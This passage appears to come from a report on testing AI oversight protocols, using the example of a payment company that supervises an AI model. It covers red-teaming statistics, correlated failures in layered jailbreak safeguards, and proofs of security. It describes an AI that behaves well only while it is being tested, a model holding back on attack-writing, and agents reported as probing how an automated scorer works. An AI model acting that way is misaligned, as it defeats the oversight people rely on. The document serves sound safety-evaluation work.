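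The rows for changes to each pixel directly measure overfitting. Training improved both scores up to moderate strength. From moderate to strong, the score on the known attack rose by 17 points while the average on unlisted attacks fell by about five. Designers who tested only the known attack would have chosen the strong version without seeing the drop. The payment company could watch for the same turning point by scoring successive versions on an attack family that it doesn't tune on, though that family could no longer serve as a clean final test.

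Limiting the total change helped substantially against five of the six unlisted attacks but not against fog. Kang and colleagues also tried AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary edits. It raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 on a comparable classifier without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. This gain is smaller, but AugMix can't overfit to a set of attacks because it trains without them.

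### Do layered defences fail on the same attacks?

A company might accept that each check misses some new attacks and hope that another check catches them. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same ones. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two checks that each miss 20% will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5 and 20% if they always miss the same attacks.

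*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that people confuse three different measurements of failing together. For the payment protocol, they would be:

| Measurement | Test | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals | Attack each check separately, with attacks made for it | Whether the same frauds are possible past each check |
| Same attacks | Send identical payments through both checks | Whether one check catches what the other misses |
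| Whole protocol | Attack all the checks together | What an attacker would actually achieve |

The results can differ widely. An attacker might be able to get a redirected payment past either check alone, but the other check would have stopped any payment that got through.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023, and attacked each one with a search that took it into account. Most pairs of safeguards seemed to share many weaknesses, but no pair clearly overlapped more than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Leaving out the guard model, a separate language model that blocked nearly everything in this test, the correlations between safeguards for shared goals ran from 0.49 to 0.65. The two unprotected runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than the measurement error.

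Some harmful requests are easier to get answered, whatever safeguards surround the model. Controlling for this reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. A company that finds two checks missing the same frauds should therefore measure how often those frauds succeed without any checks before attributing the shared misses to similarities between the checks.

Comparing safeguards on identical attacks can also mislead. On 800 shared prompts, the results of two of the safeguards were perfectly correlated because neither blocked anything; both passed every request to the model and returned its answer unchanged. The researchers therefore recommend including a run without defences in every such comparison.

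The researchers left the guard model out of the test of the whole stack because almost no attacks succeeded with it in place. Multiplying the attack success rates against the other six safeguards, which assumes they fail independently, predicts that 14% of attacks would get past all six. On 47% of requests, separate attacks had beaten every one of the six. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard.

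They attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Luck in the search may explain some of it, since a pair of safeguards that blocked almost nothing also showed a seven-point gap. Around a more cautious model, Llama 2, the same six safeguards let through 6.3%, again more than the predicted 1.3%.

The full stack of seven layers, including the guard model, let through 2% of attacks, and the guard model alone let through 3%. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers added any protection, but they raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

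One of the six safeguards, a filter that looks for unnatural text, blocked all 100 prompts built with an older attack but none of the 100 built with a newer attack that produces fluent text. The guard model was effective against both, but much less so against the second attack family described earlier. The experiment used two small, older models and 100 harmful requests, so its percentages may not apply to current systems. Its controls would still be useful in any test of layered checks.

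### Why some new attacks fail and others succeed

The results of *Rapid Response* and the Go study seem to conflict on whether a defence tuned on known attacks also stops variants of them. The most likely reason is that the jailbreak variants in *Rapid Response* existed before the filter was trained to block them, while the Go attackers trained against the repaired program. This is easier to see when the evidence is sorted by both how new the attack was and whether it was adapted to the defence.

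| | Attacks made without access to the tuned defence | Attacks developed against the tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of a known family | Jailbreaks: success fell by 93.6% | Go: new attackers won 59% to 75% of games at 4,096 search steps |
| New families | Intrusion detectors in 1999: caught 19%, compared with 72% of old attacks | Image classifiers: average score rose from 14 to 51 out of 100. Go: an attacker with a new idea won 91% of games at 512 steps |

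Tuning works best in the top left cell of the table. The 2025 re-test of language-model defences also fits the top row, because MetaSecAlign's extra training stopped most fixed attacks but hardly any from the search attacker.

Other differences could also contribute. Peng and colleagues trained their filter on up to 1,000 imitations of each example, while KataGo's developer devoted a few tenths of a percent of practice games to the attack. But more practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the nine-round program spent 18% of its games on attackers and still lost. The Go figures are also for the best attacker found, while the jailbreak and image figures are averages over several attacks. Averaging makes the jailbreak and image defences look better. Training an attacker against the *Rapid Response* filter would separate these explanations.

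The bottom row is harder to interpret because new families differ in how much they resemble old ones. In the 1998 DARPA evaluation, detectors caught new attacks that left familiar traces but missed many that didn't. The image classifiers had the same trouble with fog. A repair can work against a new family when the old and new families leave evidence that the same check examines. For example, the phone call exposes both false accounts and invented suppliers.

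A set of known attacks is therefore more useful to the payment company if its attackers are outsiders copying published methods than if the assistant can practise on a copy of the checks. To test how general a repair is, the company can ask its red team to get past the repaired protocol with a variation on the same idea, and record how long it takes. If the original attack took two weeks to develop and the variant takes an afternoon, the repair mostly stopped the specific attack, as a blocklist would, and not the idea behind it.

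## Can any attack test show that a protocol is safe?

Sometimes the red team works for weeks without getting past the repaired protocol. Sceptics say this result is worth little to the company because it shows only that this team, with this budget, did not find a way through.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because a better attacker might succeed where a tested one failed. As a result, Herley notes, nobody can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary for security. A critic of the payment protocol could demand a second reviewer and then a third, and no test result could show that either was unnecessary.

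The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, quotes him and disagrees, arguing that testers can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new, and that this probability can be low enough to be useful. The company would then ask how often the protocol misses attacks of a given kind, which it can test, instead of whether the protocol is safe.

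### What 300 failed attacks prove

If a protocol misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it stops all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 attacks, that is about 5%. A company whose protocol stops 300 out of 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general:

upper limit on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n version to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. This version works well for more than 30 cases.

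A miss rate of 1% may still be too high. An assistant that could make 300 independent attempts against such a protocol would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also assumes that the 300 results are independent, and attacks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With five families of sixty attacks and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attacks are worth about 43 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 7%. (Kaur describes the correction as a first approximation.)

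Published results don't always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

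Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 came from families A to E, the protocol could miss every attack from family F and the test result would be the same.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In July 2026 Kaur proposed a way to calculate, before running a test, how much it could possibly show. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, within a fixed testing budget. For the payment protocol, the worrying hypothesis might be that it misses a share p of attacks, and the acceptable one that it misses half as many. If all n tests come out clean, the company should multiply its odds on the worrying hypothesis by

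[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Suppose the company initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely and runs 520 tests. If p is 1%, a clean result reduces the probability of the worrying hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

Cutting the odds by a chosen factor takes roughly 2 × ln(factor) / p clean tests, so misses that are ten times rarer require ten times as many tests. By the same formula, 100,000 clean tests can halve the odds only if p is above about 1 in 72,000.

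| True miss rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur then checked eight widely used AI test suites, each with 250 to 2,100 items, against these requirements. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1%. Kaur concludes that clean results are informative about frequent harms but are far from enough to rule out rare catastrophic ones. The first part of this conclusion contradicts critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

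Comparing two models takes more data. Even at a harm rate of 1%, the largest suite has only a 59% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The paper is a single-author preprint, though its mathematics is easy to check. The audit covers less than its name suggests, because Kaur took only the size from each suite and assumed the harm rates. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

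Kaur also reports that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the acceptable hypothesis, which predicts two or three failures, over the worrying one, which predicts about five. The company still shouldn't dismiss a missed payment. If the red team can repeat the miss, it has proved that there is a way through, and Kaur agrees that no clean result can show whether one exists.

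The same reasoning applies to red teams that adapt, but a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts and learns from each one. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the team would beat an unsafe protocol compared with an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, if a team beats unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the protocol is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team beats acceptable systems 85% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

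A company can estimate the rate for unsafe protocols by giving the team a deliberately weakened copy of the protocol, as in a blind audit. The rate for acceptable protocols is harder to estimate because someone must first know that a protocol is acceptable.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The company could also try to estimate how many weaknesses its red teams have missed. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows a method from ecologists, who catch some frogs in a pond, mark and release them, and later count how many frogs in a second catch are marked.

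Say one team finds 12 kinds of weakness in the payment protocol. Another team, working separately, finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first team found. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses, its ten are half the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. (Geer prefers a version that corrects for small numbers, which gives 19.4.)

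For this to work, the company must not fix the flaws the first team finds until the second team has finished. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this procedure for software and warns that the estimate may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. A company that is repeatedly attacking and repairing its protocol has the same problem.

The method also assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a protocol has 50 weaknesses, 10 easy to find and 40 hard. Each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds eight easy weaknesses and two hard ones, and the two lists share about 6.5. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 6.5, or about 15, when the true total is 50. It is too low because both teams find mostly the easy weaknesses, and the more their lists overlap,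 the lower the estimate. The error would be worse if the two teams had the same training.

The estimate can also err upward: it will be too high if one team studies only bank details and the other only amounts, because they will share few findings.

There may be no meaningful total to estimate. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited. He recommends putting more effort into distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a failure. If oversight protocols are similar, an estimate that four weaknesses remain probably covers only those that teams like these would find.

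Another estimate avoids the total altogether. The Good-Turing formula, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good and which he credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next attack in a sample reveals something new:

chance of a new kind of weakness ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (attacks in the sample)

If a red team collects 300 successful attacks and nine kinds of weakness appear only once, the chance that the next successful attack exploits a new kind is about 3%. When many kinds appear only once, there are probably many more rare kinds still to find.

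*STADS* applies the formula to a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading library, 447 paths through the software had each come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes, so without the formula the tester would have had little idea how thorough the search had been. But the estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

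In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the formula to faults that users report. They point out that the meaning of the result depends on who does the sampling. If a fuzzer does it, the result is the chance that the fuzzer will find a new fault. If users do it, the result is the share of users who will encounter an unknown fault. If a red team does it, the result can only predict what the same red team would find next.

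Their "upper bound" also holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A company that wants 95% confidence needs to add a margin to the estimate.

### Can a red team stand in for the AI?

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that a Good-Turing estimate applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources than the tester. If the company is worried about an attack by the AI system under supervision, it may not be able to assume that the attacker's resources are limited in this way.

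The assistant may be more capable than the red team. The company can narrow the gap by having the assistant's own model write attacks, but the model might hold back, and a later version might write better ones. The company can also give the red team advantages that the assistant lacks, such as the reviewer's checklist and the suspicion scores. If the team still fails, the case for the protocol depends on whether those advantages outweigh the assistant's greater ability. Nobody can measure this directly, and it becomes less plausible that they do as models improve.

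The system may also pursue a goal that the red team didn't think of. METR concluded in its August 2026 report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A red team that scores itself only on stolen money could miss a system that tries to change its own instructions or learn how the checks work. The company should therefore have the team attack the protocol with several goals.

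The assistant might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant would attack openly, even in tests, and another 5% chance that it would attack only in real use. A long series of clean tests can rule out the first possibility, but the chance of the second then rises slightly, to 5/95 or about 5.3%, and more tests would not reduce it. Kaur similarly argues that when models adopt a single strategy after inferring that someone is testing them, each additional result adds little information.

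This is one of the best reasons to use a red team. Its members attack as hard as they can whatever the assistant intends, so the company doesn't have to rely on the assistant to reveal its worst behaviour. The assistant's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem when the company treats its good behaviour in tests as evidence, or uses the assistant's model to write the attacks. The human reviewer may recognise a test too, and will probably read payments more carefully during a week when the red team is working. The company can avoid this by mixing the attacks into ordinary traffic without warning the reviewer.

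### Guarantees by design or proof

The company could instead try to make some attacks impossible. For example, the payment system could block payments to any account that the supplier hasn't confirmed. If the rule holds, a more capable assistant is no better than a weak one at redirecting payments.

Researchers have tried to provide guarantees for image classifiers through certified robustness, a mathematical assurance that no alteration below a certain size can change a picture's label. One method, randomised smoothing, works like this:

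1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each.
2. Let the classifier label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate how large an alteration would have to be to change that answer.

The size of the guarantee is

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the copies, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. In a small picture made up of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change a single value by up to 0.64 without changing the label. If the attacker changes all the values equally, the guarantee covers only about 0.012 each, or three steps on the usual 255-step scale.

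Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates don't yet amount to security. A certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same. If an attacker has already altered the picture, the certified label can be wrong. Similarly, a proof that small edits to an invoice can't change its suspicion score would not show whether the invoice was genuine.

Certificates also cover only the kind of change that the proof considers, so a guarantee about small changes to colour values is unlikely to cover a rotated picture. Certificates may even help an attacker who can see them, by showing where not to search. Cullen and colleagues worry most that organisations will hear the word "guarantee" and drop other precautions, which would make the certificates "security theater".

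Supporters reply that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but expect the way guarantees are presented to make users careless. Even if they are right about users, the mathematics still holds, so a company that reads the conditions of a guarantee can benefit from it.

Results have been more encouraging for conventional software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a DARPA project to build vehicle software with proofs that certain faults could not occur. A professional red team first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with all the documents and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. Researchers then rewrote most of a small drone's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team had the new source code and another six weeks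 but could not break in.

In the next phase, the researchers added an unproven camera program to the drone and gave the red team full control of that program. This is closer to an oversight protocol, where the untrusted part is already inside the system. During a flight, the team destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight controls.

The red team's failure was unusually good evidence because the team had already shown that it could break into the unproven versions. Kaur recommends this kind of check. The proofs also gave a reason for the failure other than bad luck or lack of skill.

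Such proofs take a lot of work. The drone relied on seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report that it took two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. Much of an oversight protocol can't be proved correct this way, because nobody can state in full what makes a payment honest or what a tired reviewer will notice. The company could perhaps prove that the assistant cannot release a payment without a reviewer's approval, but not that the reviewer will approve only honest payments.

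### Guarantees also need testing

A proof holds only if its assumptions are true, so testers reply that somebody has to check them. The drone proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the project excluded attackers with physical access. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. On this view, a successful attack on a system that was proven secure shows which assumption was wrong, and the designers can correct it.

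One example is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) that its designers had proved correct. Fisher and colleagues recount how the researcher John Regehr tested it and other compilers with large numbers of random programs and found 325 bugs in all, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model that the proof relied on. In six years of processor time, he found none of the errors in CompCert's proven middle part that he found in every other compiler.

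Cryptographers have had a similar experience. *Status Report on the First Round*, from the competition that produced the AES encryption standard, describes a candidate called DFC. Its designers had proved, under a particular mathematical model, that one component made it secure against some forms of attack. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with methods outside that model. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added value.

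The payment company's rule about confirmed accounts protects the money only if the confirmation really comes from the supplier, the assistant has no other way to send a payment, and staff don't override the rule when they are in a hurry. A red team can test each of these assumptions separately, which is a narrower task than searching for every possible fraud. But if 300 attempts to get a false account confirmed all fail, such attempts could still succeed up to 1% of the time, and that limit applies only to attempts like those 300.
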